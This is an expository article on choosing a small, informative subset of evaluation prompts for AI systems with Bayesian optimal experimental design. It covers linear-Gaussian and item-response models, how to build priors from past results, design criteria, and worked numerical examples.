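# Choosing evaluation prompts for AI systems by Bayesian optimal experimental design

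## Testing an AI system as an experiment with a limited budget

Bayesian optimal experimental design is a branch of statistics for choosing which measurements to make. Experimenters write down what they already believe about the unknown quantities, calculate how much each possible set of measurements would reduce their uncertainty, and carry out the best set within their budget. Statisticians developed the theory through work on crops, drugs and laboratory instruments. In principle, it applies equally to testing an AI system, where a measurement means giving the system a prompt and scoring the answer.

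Suppose an evaluator has 5,000 prompts for a new language model, including mathematics problems, legal questions, coding tasks and requests that the model should refuse, but can afford to test only 100 of them. Each answer requires computing time or a fee to the model's provider, and then a person or another model has to judge it. A random sample of 100 prompts would give a usable average score, but the evaluator wants to know whether a different set of 100 would provide more information.

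For short questions that a script can mark, the saving may not be worth the trouble, since running everything is cheap. Agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps with tools, cost much more to test. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, at several hundred dollars, and one pass over its sister benchmark SWE-bench Multimodal at more than $2,200 for the costliest of three frontier models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of roughly $800 in fees to take one agent through a selection of benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of agent tests, and about $46,000 for the 242 agent runs in its data. Scoring adds to the cost. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, a language model scores four of the main metrics, which is a separate expense. That test takes 1,875 conversations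 per model at four to five minutes each, or at least 125 hours of talk.

### The linear-Gaussian model

The evaluator has a finite pool of n candidate prompts and a budget k, which is the number of prompts they may run (or the total cost, if prices differ). They want to learn the system's abilities, which are d unknown numbers collected in a vector θ. An ability here is any stable property of the system that affects its answers, such as skill at algebra or a tendency to answer safely.

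Each prompt has a prompt vector x, also d numbers long, which records how strongly the answer depends on each ability. A geometry problem in Portuguese might have the vector (0.9, 0.4) on the abilities "mathematics" and "Portuguese". The model then assumes that the score y on a prompt is

y = x·θ + noise,

where x·θ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. If a system's abilities are (1.5, −0.5), measured relative to an average system, the expected score on the geometry problem is 1.35 − 0.2 = 1.15. Noise stands for everything else: luck in how the system happened to answer, a judge's mistake, some quirk of the wording. The model takes it to follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, independently for each prompt. The variance of 1 is only a choice of units, because dividing a prompt's score and vector by the noise's standard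 deviation brings any other known value to 1.

Before testing, the evaluator also has beliefs about θ, perhaps from earlier versions of the system. These form the prior, a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and covariance A⁻¹. The matrix A is the prior precision, and large values in it mean that the evaluator is already fairly sure of θ.

Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplication. The prior density is proportional to exp(−½ θᵀAθ), and each answer yᵢ contributes a factor exp(−½ (yᵢ − xᵢ·θ)²). Multiplying these factors over a selected set S of prompts adds up their exponents, which gives −½ times

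θᵀAθ + Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ·θ)² = θᵀ(A + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)θ − 2θᵀ Σ xᵢyᵢ + Σ yᵢ².

Here xᵢxᵢᵀ is the d-by-d table of products of the prompt vector's entries with one another. The last term does not involve θ and drops out. What remains is quadratic in θ, so the updated belief, the posterior, is again Gaussian, and the matrix in the quadratic term is its precision:

posterior covariance = (A + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹

posterior mean = (A + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ xᵢyᵢ

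The sum Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ is the information matrix, and each selected prompt adds one term to it. Dereziński, Liang and Mahoney (2019), in *Bayesian experimental design using regularized determinantal point processes*, start from the same formulas with a general noise variance. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) survey the field in *Optimal experimental design* and give a version that allows correlated noise. They point out that the answers affect the posterior mean but not the posterior covariance, a property on which everything else depends.

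With one ability and two prompts, the matrices reduce to single numbers. Suppose the prior variance is 1, so A = 1, and the prompts have x = 1 and x = 2. Running only the weaker prompt leaves a variance of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Running only the stronger one leaves 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and running both leaves 1/(1 + 1 + 4), about 0.17. If the evaluator runs both and sees scores of 1 and 3, the posterior mean is (1×1 + 2×3)/6, about 1.17. With scores of −1 and 0, it would be about −0.17. The variance is about 0.17 in either case because it doesn't depend on the scores, so an evaluator who can run only one prompt knows in advance that the stronger one will reduce the variance more.

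Scores of −3 and 6 would imply an ability of −3 on one prompt and +3 on the other. These estimates conflict sharply given noise of variance 1, but the formula would still give 0.17. It treats the prompt vectors and the noise level as known, so evidence that they are wrong cannot change the result.

Getting the covariances right matters more than whether the distributions are Gaussian. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) uses a Gaussian model to predict a language model's scores on some benchmarks from its scores on others, although statistical tests reject normality for most of the benchmarks. Smola argues that the Gaussian formula also gives the linear prediction with the smallest expected squared error for any distribution with the same means and covariances. The same holds for estimates of θ.

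A prior lets an evaluator run fewer prompts than there are abilities. Without one (A = 0), as Dereziński and colleagues note, the problem is ill-defined when the budget is smaller than the number of abilities, because some direction in θ goes unmeasured and its variance is infinite. *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026), a method from Google DeepMind and Imperial College London, needs a prior for this reason. It puts benchmark questions in the same group if earlier models had identical records on them, and gives the new model a separate ability for each group, so there can be nearly as many abilities as questions. Under its prior, the new model will probably score similarly on two groups if earlier models did, so an answer in one group is also evidence about similar groups.

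### Choosing k prompts out of n

The evaluator's task is now a mathematical problem. Among all sets S of k prompts from the pool, find the one that minimises

f((A + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹), with the sum running over the prompts in S,

where f is a criterion that turns the posterior covariance into a single number. With one ability no choice arises, since the matrix is already a number. With several, f might be the sum of the variances, the determinant, or the variance of one overall score, and these can favour different prompts.

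The evaluator has to judge whole selections of prompts, because prompts overlap and the value of each depends on which others are chosen. Rating each prompt separately and taking the top 100 ignores this overlap. For example, suppose two abilities are uncorrelated and each has prior variance 1, and let f be the sum of the two variances, which starts at 2. Two prompts have the vector (2, 0) and a third has (0, 1). Either of the first two lowers f to 1.2 when run alone, while the third lowers it only to 1.5, so choosing the top two by individual rating would select the identical pair. Running that pair lowers f to 1/9 + 1, or about 1.11, whereas running one of them with the third prompt lowers it to 1/5 + 1/2 = 0.7.

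There are too many possible selections to list. Even if the evaluator cuts the pool from 5,000 prompts to 1,000, there are about 6.4 × 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 of them. Choosing just 10 from 1,000 allows 2.6 × 10²³ selections, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about eight million years. The usual aim is therefore to find a selection that is provably close to the best. Dereziński and colleagues, for instance, look for one whose criterion value is at most 1 + ε times the lowest attainable, for some small ε, in a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Such a search can still take a lot of computation, but it doesn't require running any prompts.

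### Origins

Historians of statistics usually credit the Danish statistician Kirstine Smith with founding optimal experimental design. In *On the Standard Deviations of Adjusted and Interpolated Values*, Smith (1918) asked how an experimenter with time or money for only a limited number of observations should place them to gain "the maximum amount of knowledge". Lohr, in *Kirstine Smith, Statistical Pioneer*, gives the example of a researcher whose budget covers n fields and who must decide how much fertiliser to spread on each to fit a curve of yield against dose.

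For a straight line, Smith put half the observations at each end of the range. An observation at position t, on a scale from −1 to 1, has the vector (1, t) and so adds t² to the slope's entry in the information matrix. Since t² is 1 at the ends but averages 1/3 over an even spread, the even spread needs three times as many observations to estimate the slope equally well. For curves up to the sixth degree, Smith found that the best placement uses only the minimum number of distinct positions needed to determine the curve. This is efficient, but it provides no way to check whether the curve has the right shape. Smith also worked out compromises that combine an even spread with extra observations at the ends. An evaluator faces the same trade-off, since a hundred prompts that are ideal under the assumed model may include none that could reveal a fault in it.

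In *Optimum Designs in Regression Problems* (1959), Kiefer and Wolfowitz made the calculations far easier by working with proportions of observations and ignoring, as an approximation, that counts must be whole numbers. To estimate the cubic term of a cubic curve, they put one sixth of the observations at each end of the range and one third at each of the points halfway between the centre and the ends. Equal numbers at equally spaced points would require over 38% more observations to reach the same variance. In *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems* (1960), they proved that the proportions that minimise the determinant of the covariance matrix also minimise the largest variance of any prediction. This result gives a simple test of whether a proposed design is optimal. They added that rounding the proportions to whole numbers makes a design only slightly worse when there are many observations.

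Kiefer and Wolfowitz let the experimenter observe the same point repeatedly, so rounding one sixth of 100 observations to 17 hardly changes the design. Rounding matters more for prompts, because an evaluator normally runs each prompt once or not at all, and an allocation of 0.3 runs is not close to either. Repeating a prompt helps only in part, because it averages out random variation in the system's answers but not the effect of any quirk in the prompt's wording.

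The Bayesian approach goes back to Dennis Lindley, who in the 1950s proposed judging an experiment by the information it should yield on average. By 1995 there was a substantial theory, which Chaloner and Verdinelli reviewed in *Bayesian Experimental Design*. They framed design as a decision in which the experimenter states what the experiment is for, averages over everything still unknown (including the data), and picks the design with the best average result. They described the whole-number version of this problem as "a hard integer programming problem". They also knew of almost no case in which anyone had formally used the theory to design a real scientific experiment before running it.

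### Where an AI evaluation departs from the model

Many answers are scored only as right (1) or wrong (0). The linear model does not suit these scores because its predictions can exceed 1 and it assumes constant noise. If the chance of a pass is p, the variance of the score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a prompt that the system passes half the time and under 0.05 for one that it passes 95% of the time. How much the evaluator learns from a prompt therefore depends on the ability being tested, and, as Huan and colleagues explain, it is unclear which value of θ to use when calculating the information matrix. Chaloner and Verdinelli discuss an older example of this problem, in which a Minnesota laboratory measured the potency of drug batches by giving each of six doses to ten mice and counting survivors a week later. Which doses are worth trying depends on the potency that the laboratory wants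 to find. The linear model can still work well in practice. Cordero Encinar and colleagues found that models designed for pass-or-fail scores were slower and less accurate, and they kept the Gaussian model as their default. Their result concerns how well the method estimates a benchmark average, and it does not extend the linear model's mathematical guarantees to pass-or-fail answers.

The prompt vectors are also unknown. An evaluator has to infer what a prompt measures from the records of earlier systems, whereas a researcher who spreads fertiliser knows the dose. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, skip the vectors and predict the full benchmark score directly from scores on a subset of questions, but fitting this prediction also requires past results. The outlook is good where records are plentiful. Across 5,452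 language models and the 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU, Smola finds that two underlying dimensions account for 90% of the variance in scores, though these scores are averages over whole subjects and single prompts are bound to be noisier. In a collection of 83 models and 49 benchmarks with two thirds of the scores missing, too few models have scores on the same benchmarks for Smola to estimate the correlations well. Pass-or-fail records are also coarse. Five earlier systems can produce at most 32 different patterns of passes and failures, so a pool of 5,000 prompts falls into at most 32 groups whose members look identical. When many questions share a pattern, Cordero Encinar and colleagues draw questions at random instead of calculating which to select, because the groups can hide differences that matter for the new model. Smola also cautions that the guarantees of any method of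 this kind hold for the estimated correlations, and a selection that is near-optimal for those may still predict a new model badly.

Smith's experimenter could place an observation anywhere in the range, but an evaluator can choose only from a pool of prompts that someone has already written or generated. If no prompt in the pool tests some ability, and the prior does not link that ability to the others, testing leaves its variance unchanged. Generated prompts have a different problem, which is redundancy. Suppose a language model has produced ten paraphrases of one question, each with x = 1, for an ability with prior variance 1. The formula treats the answers as ten independent measurements and gives a variance of 1/11, or about 0.09. If the paraphrases share whatever quirk makes the question misleading, and that quirk is the only source of noise, the ten answers provide no more information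 than one, and the true variance is 0.5.

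## Describing each prompt by numbers and setting the prior

The linear model needs a vector for every prompt and a prior for the abilities, and an evaluator usually starts with neither. But they often have a table of old results, with a row for each previously tested system, a column for each prompt, and a pass or fail in each cell. They can fit a model from educational testing to this table, or calculate directly how scores on different prompts vary together. If no table exists, or a prompt is too new to be in it, they have to work from the prompt's text.

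### Fitting difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory is a family of models that psychologists developed for exams. The simplest is the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, which gives each prompt a difficulty b. A system with ability θ then passes with probability

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

Ability and difficulty share one scale, and a system whose ability equals b has an even chance. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a:

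P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Discrimination determines how sharply the pass probability changes when ability is close to the difficulty (*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, 2025). The table gives pass probabilities for three invented prompts.

| Ability θ | Easy prompt (a = 1, b = −1) | Hard prompt (a = 1, b = 1) | Hard, sharp prompt (a = 3, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
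| 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The sharp prompt separates a system of ability 0 from one of ability 2 very well, but it is nearly useless for weak systems, which all fail it. Fisher information measures how much one answer adds to the precision of the estimate of θ. For the two-parameter model it equals a²p(1 − p), where p is the pass probability. At ability 1, the sharp prompt provides 2.25 and the ordinary hard prompt 0.25. At ability −1, the sharp prompt provides 0.02 and the ordinary one 0.10.

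With several abilities, θ becomes a vector, and each prompt gets a list of weights K, one per ability. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, write the model as

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(K·θ − δ))),

where α is the discrimination and δ the difficulty. Each answer then adds α²p(1 − p)KKᵀ to the information matrix. This has the same form as the xxᵀ of the linear model, so the evaluator can read off a prompt vector, x = α√(p(1 − p)) K. If α = 2 and K = (0.8, 0.6), the vector is (0.8, 0.6) for a system that passes half the time and only about (0.35, 0.26) for one that passes 95% of the time. Only the length changes with the system's ability, not the direction. To get a single vector, the evaluator has to plug in a guess, such as the average ability of past systems.

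Some versions add a third parameter, a floor for lucky guesses, and some also add a fourth, a ceiling below 1 for flawed questions. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, fitted versions with one to four parameters to the answers of 189 language models on 31,554 multiple-choice questions, then predicted answers they had hidden. Going from one parameter to two raised accuracy only from 80.9% to 81.6%, but it improved log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, much more clearly, from 0.444 to 0.391. Adding the floor lowered log loss to 0.384, and adding the ceiling did not lower it further. Two parameters are probably enough for most evaluators.

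The fit needs results from many different systems, but few systems are available. A school exam may have thousands of candidates and fifty questions, whereas AI benchmarks tend to have tens of thousands of questions and, as Fei and colleagues point out, only tens or hundreds of systems. Asking one system the same question repeatedly does not add independent respondents, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Large leaderboards can also contain fewer distinct systems than entries. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but these include only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of model family and size.

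Evaluators can learn more about each system if they record more than pass or fail. Fei and colleagues modelled how much probability each language model gave to every answer option, and found that knowing which wrong answers each model favoured doubled the average Fisher information per question. This method requires access to those probabilities and applies only to questions with fixed options.

Some prompts do not fit the model. If every past system passed a prompt, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated difficulty falls, so the estimate goes to minus infinity unless a prior keeps it finite. Krumdick and colleagues drop such prompts from the fit and predict that a new system will do what all the others did. *JE-IRT* (2025) shows real questions with discriminations near zero, and some with negative discriminations, which stronger systems are more likely to fail. A negative value may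 come from a wrong answer key or from a second ability that the model leaves out, so an evaluator should read those prompts before deciding what to do with them.

### Using the covariance of past scores

The second approach makes no assumption about the shape of the pass curve. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind method for estimating failure rates, computes each prompt's vector by subtracting the average from the prompt's past scores and dividing by √(N − 1), where N is the number of past systems. Multiplying two prompt vectors, as in x·θ, gives exactly the sample covariance of the two prompts' scores.

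For example, suppose four past systems scored 1, 1, 0, 0 on prompt A and 1, 0, 1, 0 on prompt B. Both prompts average 0.5, and their vectors are (0.29, 0.29, −0.29, −0.29) and (0.29, −0.29, 0.29, −0.29). The dot product of these vectors is 0, so a system's score on A is no evidence about its score on B. A prompt C with scores 0, 0, 1, 1 would have a covariance of −1/3 with A, so a pass on A would lower the expected score on C.

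In this version, a new system's score on a prompt is the prompt's past average plus x·θ plus noise. There is one ability for each past system, and the prior precision A is the identity matrix. The centred scores and the vectors must be rescaled in the usual way to give the noise a variance of 1. The method requires a score for every past system on every prompt in the pool.

A prompt that all past systems passed gets a vector of zeros. The prior then treats a pass by the new system as certain, apart from noise, so there is no reason to run the prompt under any selection rule based on this prior. Passes by all five systems in the table would not justify that certainty. Cordero Encinar and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the prior covariance between two groups of questions to α exp(−β × D), where D is the average squared difference between past systems' scores on the two groups. Every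 group then has prior variance α, even if every past system passed it. With β = 5, two groups have a correlation of 0.37 if one of five past systems differed on them, and below 0.01 if all five differed. The method estimates α and β from the new system's answers as they come in.

With few past systems, even a simpler description can work better. *Learning More from Less* (2026) describes each question only by the share of past systems that passed it, because regressions on the full list of past scores gave unstable estimates. Using this share made rankings of new models more reliable when there were few past systems, although a legal question and a coding task that are equally hard get the same description.

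### Working from the text

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) turns each question into an embedding of 4,096 numbers and fits a linear formula that predicts difficulty from them. Across its datasets, the predicted difficulties fit the answers about as well as difficulties estimated in the usual way from past results. This was also true for held-out questions. The formula uses the one-parameter model and predicts only difficulty, so it does not show which abilities a prompt draws on. Fitting it also requires past results on other questions.

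If there are no past results of any kind, the evaluator can use the embedding itself as the prompt vector. This assumes that a system will do equally well on similar texts, but that assumption can easily fail. Two arithmetic problems about apples may have nearly the same embedding even though one takes two steps and the other takes twelve. When past results on other benchmarks are available, Huang and colleagues train a small network to adjust the embeddings until similarity between them matches similarity in scores.

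### Setting the prior, and how many abilities to allow

Past systems also provide the prior. After fitting a model with several abilities, Krumdick and colleagues use the mean and covariance of the past systems' estimated abilities as the prior mean and covariance for a new system. The linear model's prior has mean 0, so an evaluator measures abilities relative to the past average.

A prior of this kind can save a lot of testing. Suppose that mathematics and coding each have variance 1 among past systems, with a correlation of 0.8. One mathematics prompt with the vector (2, 0) reduces the variance of mathematics to 0.2 and the variance of coding to 0.49, without any coding prompts. But the figure of 0.49 is wrong if the new system doesn't follow the pattern of past systems, for example because its developer trained it mainly on code.

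The choice of past systems therefore matters. If the table includes thirty variants of one base model, they pull the prior mean towards themselves and make the spread of abilities look narrower than it is. Past systems unlike the new one also cause problems. Huang and colleagues built priors from different pairs of models and found that a badly chosen pair could increase the estimation error up to a hundredfold. They group models by their scores on other benchmarks, use only those in the new system's group, and give no estimate if that group has fewer than three members. For a brand-new system, which has no such scores, they use all the past systems. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) avoids the need for scores on other benchmarks by first running the new model on a small common set of questions, then choosing the past models whose answers agree best with its own.

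The evaluator must also choose the number of abilities, d. A larger d can describe the system in more detail, but it has two drawbacks.

With d abilities, each prompt needs d weights and a difficulty (the discrimination can be absorbed into the weights). A pool of 5,000 prompts therefore has 20,000 parameters with three abilities and 55,000 with ten. If there are 65 past systems, each prompt's four or eleven parameters have to be estimated from 65 passes and failures. Adding abilities also adds entries to the prior. If d is at least as large as the number of past systems, the sample covariance of their abilities has zero variance in at least one direction.

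More abilities also need a larger budget. If d abilities are uncorrelated with prior variance 1, and the evaluator divides k prompts equally among them, with each prompt measuring one ability with x = 1, each ability ends up with variance 1/(1 + k/d). With a budget of 100, that is about 0.03 for three abilities and 0.09 for ten. Reaching the same variance for ten abilities as for three takes 333 prompts. Correlations in the prior reduce the budget needed, because it depends on the number of directions in which the abilities vary a lot. The covariance method can therefore have as many abilities as past systems and still work with a small budget.

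In practice, a few abilities seem to be enough. Krumdick and colleagues found that a single factor explained almost 70% of the variance in their collection of 65 models and 163 tasks, and that at most three factors were distinguishable from those in random data. They settled on three. Later comparisons showed that the best number depends on the data. Two did well with few tasks and few prompts, three did rather badly when all prompts came from one task, and larger numbers worked better when there were many tasks and many prompts. Their final version has one general ability that affects every prompt, plus further abilities that the fitting procedure shrinks when evidence is limited. That seems a sensible default, because it behaves like a one-ability model until the data support more.

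### Errors in the prompt vectors

Every method above only estimates the prompt vectors, and errors in those estimates make the calculated posterior variance too small. If an estimated vector is the true x plus an independent error e with mean zero, the estimated xxᵀ exceeds the true one on average by the covariance of e, which makes the information matrix too large. In an extreme case, a hundred prompts have nothing to do with the ability (x = 0), but the estimates have a standard error of 0.5. The formula then gives a posterior variance of about 1/(1 + 25), or 0.04, when the true variance is still 1.

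Selection makes this worse, because a search for informative prompts tends to pick those whose information is overestimated. Suppose that 1,000 prompts all have a true discrimination of 1, and the estimates have a standard error of 0.3. The highest 10% of estimates will average about 1.53. Since information grows with the square of discrimination, the prompts with those estimates will appear more than twice as informative as they are.

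Calibration can also underestimate discrimination. *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration* (2026) discusses computerised exams that calibrate a new question by treating candidates' estimated abilities as exact. Errors in those estimates make the pass curve look flatter, which pulls the estimated discrimination towards zero. An evaluator who adds new prompts to an old pool in this way will undervalue them.

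One remedy is to average a prompt's information over the plausible values of its parameters. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, tried this on 12 models and 29,309 questions from 11 benchmarks. The starting point was PSN-IRT, a neural network that estimates each model's ability and the four parameters of each question. Mandujano Reyes put a Gaussian distribution around the weights of the network's last layer, with a spread that depends on how quickly the fit worsens away from the best values. The new criterion is the average

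Ī(θ) = E[I(θ; a, b, c, d)],

where I is Fisher information, c and d are here the floor and ceiling of the pass curve, and the average runs over the uncertain difficulty b. The other three parameters stay at their best estimates. When discrimination varied as well, the predicted probabilities became badly calibrated, apparently because a and b multiply each other in the formula and their errors compound.

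The sharp prompt from the table has information 0.02 at ability −1 if b is exactly 1. If b is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the average information there is 0.20, because the prompt may be easier than it seems. At ability 1, averaging lowers the information from 2.25 to 0.41. In the study, 88% of questions had practically zero information at the strongest model's ability under the usual point estimate, but only 6.5% did under the averaged criterion.

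Mandujano Reyes then used each criterion to select subsets of 50 to 1,000 questions and checked how well they reproduced the ranking of the 12 models on all the questions. Five subset sizes and two ways of scoring gave ten comparisons. The averaged criterion did better in all eight comparisons with 100 questions or more, and the point estimate did better in the two with 50. But neither reliably beat random selection. With 1,000 questions and re-estimated abilities, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings) was 0.909 for the averaged criterion, 0.657 for the point estimate and about 0.99 for random subsets.

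Mandujano Reyes attributes this to the reference ranking, which came from the same fitted model that scored the subsets. Any reasonably large subset could therefore recover it, and no outside ranking based on human preferences was available for these models. This explains why random selection did so well, but not really why informed selection did worse, since an easy target should help both. Rating questions one at a time, which ignores overlap, and favouring those with lucky estimates may both have contributed. The reference ranking is also uncertain, because the method could confidently identify the better model in only two of the 66 pairs.

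*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more encouraging result. They tested 18 frontier models on coding, mathematics and general knowledge, and fitted a two-parameter model jointly to right-or-wrong answers and to preferences between open-ended responses. Using only the 10% of prompts with the most Fisher information (40 to 60 per field) gave a ranking whose Spearman correlation with the full ranking was at least 0.95. With 30% of prompts, the correlation was at least 0.99.

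The test was easy, though, because Li and colleagues used the same 18 models to estimate the prompts' parameters, pick the informative prompts and check the ranking, and kept the parameters at their full-data values throughout. They showed that a small subset can summarise results an evaluator already has, but did not show whether it would rank a new model correctly.

Such a subset also goes out of date. Li and colleagues average each prompt's information over the models in the study, so the selected prompts are the ones that distinguish those models. The sharp prompt above has an information of 2.25 for a system at ability 1, but only 0.02 for one at ability 3. Li and colleagues advise recalibrating as models improve. A subset can also fail for a new system of similar overall strength, because different prompts may be hard for it.

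### Checks before selecting any prompts

An evaluator with a table of past results can test the vectors and the prior without running the new system at all.

The most important check is whether the vectors predict hidden answers. Fei and colleagues hid scattered cells of the table, so their model was fitted to other answers from every system. An evaluator faces a new system, and should hide whole systems instead. Krumdick and colleagues did this by fitting on 55 models and testing on the other 10, over 20 random splits. Hiding whole families is better still, because a close relative left in the table makes prediction too easy. When Bowyer and colleagues did so, the gap between the leading methods narrowed. Once a few of a hidden system's answers are known, the vectors should predict the rest better than each prompt's past pass rate does. If they don't, there is little point in optimising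 with them.

The evaluator should also draw past systems at random with replacement, refit everything, and see how much the results change. With several abilities, they should compare the predicted covariances between prompts rather than the vectors entry by entry. Rotating the abilities and the weights together leaves every K·θ unchanged, so two fits can have quite different vectors and make identical predictions. The evaluator can also compare the selected subsets. Bowyer and colleagues do this with a measure that is 1 if a method picks the same questions every time and 0 if every question is equally likely to be picked. On one benchmark, a clustering method chose such different subsets from different training data that its predictions fell into two separate clumps. A low value is not always bad, since a pool with many near-duplicates offers many equally good subsets, but in that case the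 predictions should stay the same.

If some prompts have only embeddings, the evaluator should compare embeddings with score-based vectors on the prompts that have past scores. Huang and colleagues compared them for Gemini 2.5 Flash on nine benchmarks, running 1% of the prompts in each. Score-based vectors gave a smaller error than embeddings on all nine. On StrategyQA, a set of reasoning questions, the estimated failure rate was off by 1.1 percentage points with score-based vectors, 2.2 with trained embeddings and 12.8 with raw ones, while the average of a random sample was off by 6.2. Raw embeddings did worse than random sampling on seven of the nine benchmarks, and trained ones did worse on five. But when the prior mean was set to 0.5 instead of an average over past models, raw embeddings beat random sampling on six, so the choice of prior mean can matter as much as the choice of vectors.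 These results cover one model at a very small budget, and the exact counts may not carry over.

If the embeddings fail this comparison, an evaluator can still get score-based vectors by running the new prompts on a dozen or so cheap older systems. This may cost less than running the prompts once on the system under test if they are short questions. With long agent tasks, the extra runs may cost more than the selection would save, in which case a random sample is safer.

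## Deciding what to estimate and choosing the criterion

After specifying the prompt vectors and a prior, the evaluator must choose the criterion f, which turns the posterior covariance C into a single number. The right criterion depends on how the results will be used. Statisticians label the usual options with letters, a practice Huan and colleagues trace to Kiefer. The A in "A-optimality" is unrelated to the prior precision A.

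| What the evaluator wants to know | Criterion | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| A profile of all the abilities | A-optimality | tr C, the sum of the variances |
| As much as possible about θ overall | D-optimality | det C |
| Scores on a target set of m prompts | V-optimality | (1/m) Σ xᵀCx, summed over the target set |
| One headline score, c·θ | c-optimality | cᵀCc |
| The worst-measured mix of abilities | E-optimality | the largest eigenvalue of C |
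| The worst-predicted prompt in the target set | G-optimality | the largest xᵀCx in the target set |

A-optimality suits a report that gives separate figures for abilities such as mathematics, coding and safe behaviour. If the evaluator reports the posterior mean, tr C is the expected squared error summed over the abilities. Huan and colleagues also give a weighted version, tr(BC). An evaluator who considers squared error in the safety estimate four times as important as in the others can use a diagonal matrix B with 4 in the safety entry and 1 in the other diagonal entries.

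V-optimality is for predicting scores on prompts that the evaluator will not run. For a prompt with vector x, xᵀCx is the variance of the predicted score, excluding noise in the answer itself. Dereziński and colleagues average this variance over the whole pool, but an evaluator could just as well average it over prompts that resemble the system's intended use.

Often the evaluator needs only the average score on the target set. This is a c-optimality problem, in which c is the average prompt vector x̄. The two criteria are related by

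(1/m) Σ xᵀCx = x̄ᵀCx̄ + (1/m) Σ (x − x̄)ᵀC(x − x̄).

The first term on the right is the variance of the average. The second is the uncertainty about how scores differ between prompts, which an evaluator who reports only the average can ignore. For example, if the estimate is 0.3 too high for mathematics and 0.3 too low for coding, the average over equal numbers of mathematics and coding prompts can still be right, even though the profile is wrong.

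E-optimality minimizes the largest uncertainty about any combination of abilities, and G-optimality minimizes the largest uncertainty about the predicted result on any prompt. These worst-case criteria suit evaluators who cannot accept high uncertainty anywhere, but a single combination of abilities or a single odd prompt can determine the whole selection even if nobody cares much about it.

### Why D-optimality maximises information

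Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty. For a Gaussian distribution with covariance C, it equals ½ log det C plus a constant that depends only on the number of abilities. The prior has covariance A⁻¹, so the reduction in entropy from testing is

½ log det(A⁻¹) − ½ log det C = ½ log [det(A + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ) / det A].

This reduction is the same whatever the answers are, because C does not depend on them, so it equals the expected information gain. Since det A is fixed, the D-optimal selection, which has the smallest det C, also has the largest expected information gain.

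Adding a prompt with vector x to a selection multiplies the determinant of the precision matrix by 1 + xᵀCx, where C is the covariance before the addition. The gain is ½ log(1 + xᵀCx), so it depends only on how uncertain the evaluator is about the score. Huan and colleagues connect this with maximum entropy sampling, in which the experimenter makes the observations whose joint outcome is hardest to predict. This strategy can select prompts whose scores are hard to predict but not useful.

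### A worked example

Suppose there are two abilities, algebra and legal knowledge, and the prior precision is the identity matrix, so the abilities are uncorrelated and each has prior variance 1. Prompts 1 and 2 both have the vector (4, 0) and are excellent tests of algebra. Prompt 3 has the vector (0, 0.9) and is a mediocre test of legal knowledge. The evaluator can run two prompts.

Running prompts 1 and 2 gives a precision matrix with 1 + 16 + 16 = 33 and 1 on its diagonal, and zeros elsewhere. Running prompts 1 and 3 gives 17 and 1.81. (Prompts 2 and 3 would give the same.) The determinants are

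- {1, 2}: 33 × 1 = 33
- {1, 3}: 17 × 1.81 = 30.77

D-optimality prefers the larger determinant of the precision matrix, since the covariance matrix then has the smaller one. It therefore selects the duplicate and leaves legal knowledge untested. The traces of the covariance matrices are

- {1, 2}: 1/33 + 1 = 1.03
- {1, 3}: 1/17 + 1/1.81 = 0.61

A-optimality prefers the smaller trace and selects the new ability.

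The two criteria disagree because D-optimality depends on proportional reductions in variance and A-optimality on absolute ones. After prompt 1, the variance of algebra is 0.059 and that of legal knowledge is still 1. Prompt 2 would cut the algebra variance by 48%, to 0.030, and prompt 3 would cut the legal variance by 45%, to 0.55. D-optimality selects prompt 2 because the determinant is the product of the variances, so only the percentage reductions matter. A-optimality selects prompt 3 because the trace is their sum, and a reduction of 0.447 is much larger than one of 0.029.

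The other criteria also disagree. In the table, lower values are better, the target set for V and G is the pool of three prompts, and c weights each ability by ½.

| Criterion | Prompts 1 and 2 | Prompts 1 and 3 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.0303 | 0.0325 | duplicate |
| A | 1.03 | 0.61 | new ability |
| V | 0.59 | 0.78 | duplicate |
| c | 0.26 | 0.15 | new ability |
| E | 1.00 | 0.55 | new ability |
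| G | 0.81 | 0.94 | duplicate |

V-optimality selects the duplicate because two of the three target prompts are about algebra, and their scores depend so strongly on algebra ability that even a small error in estimating it matters. This is the right choice for an evaluator who wants to predict scores on this pool. If the target set had one algebra prompt and two legal prompts, the values would be 0.70 and 0.61, and V-optimality would select the new ability. An evaluator who uses this criterion should therefore choose the target set more carefully than anything else, since a pool that happens to contain many algebra prompts will otherwise determine the selection.

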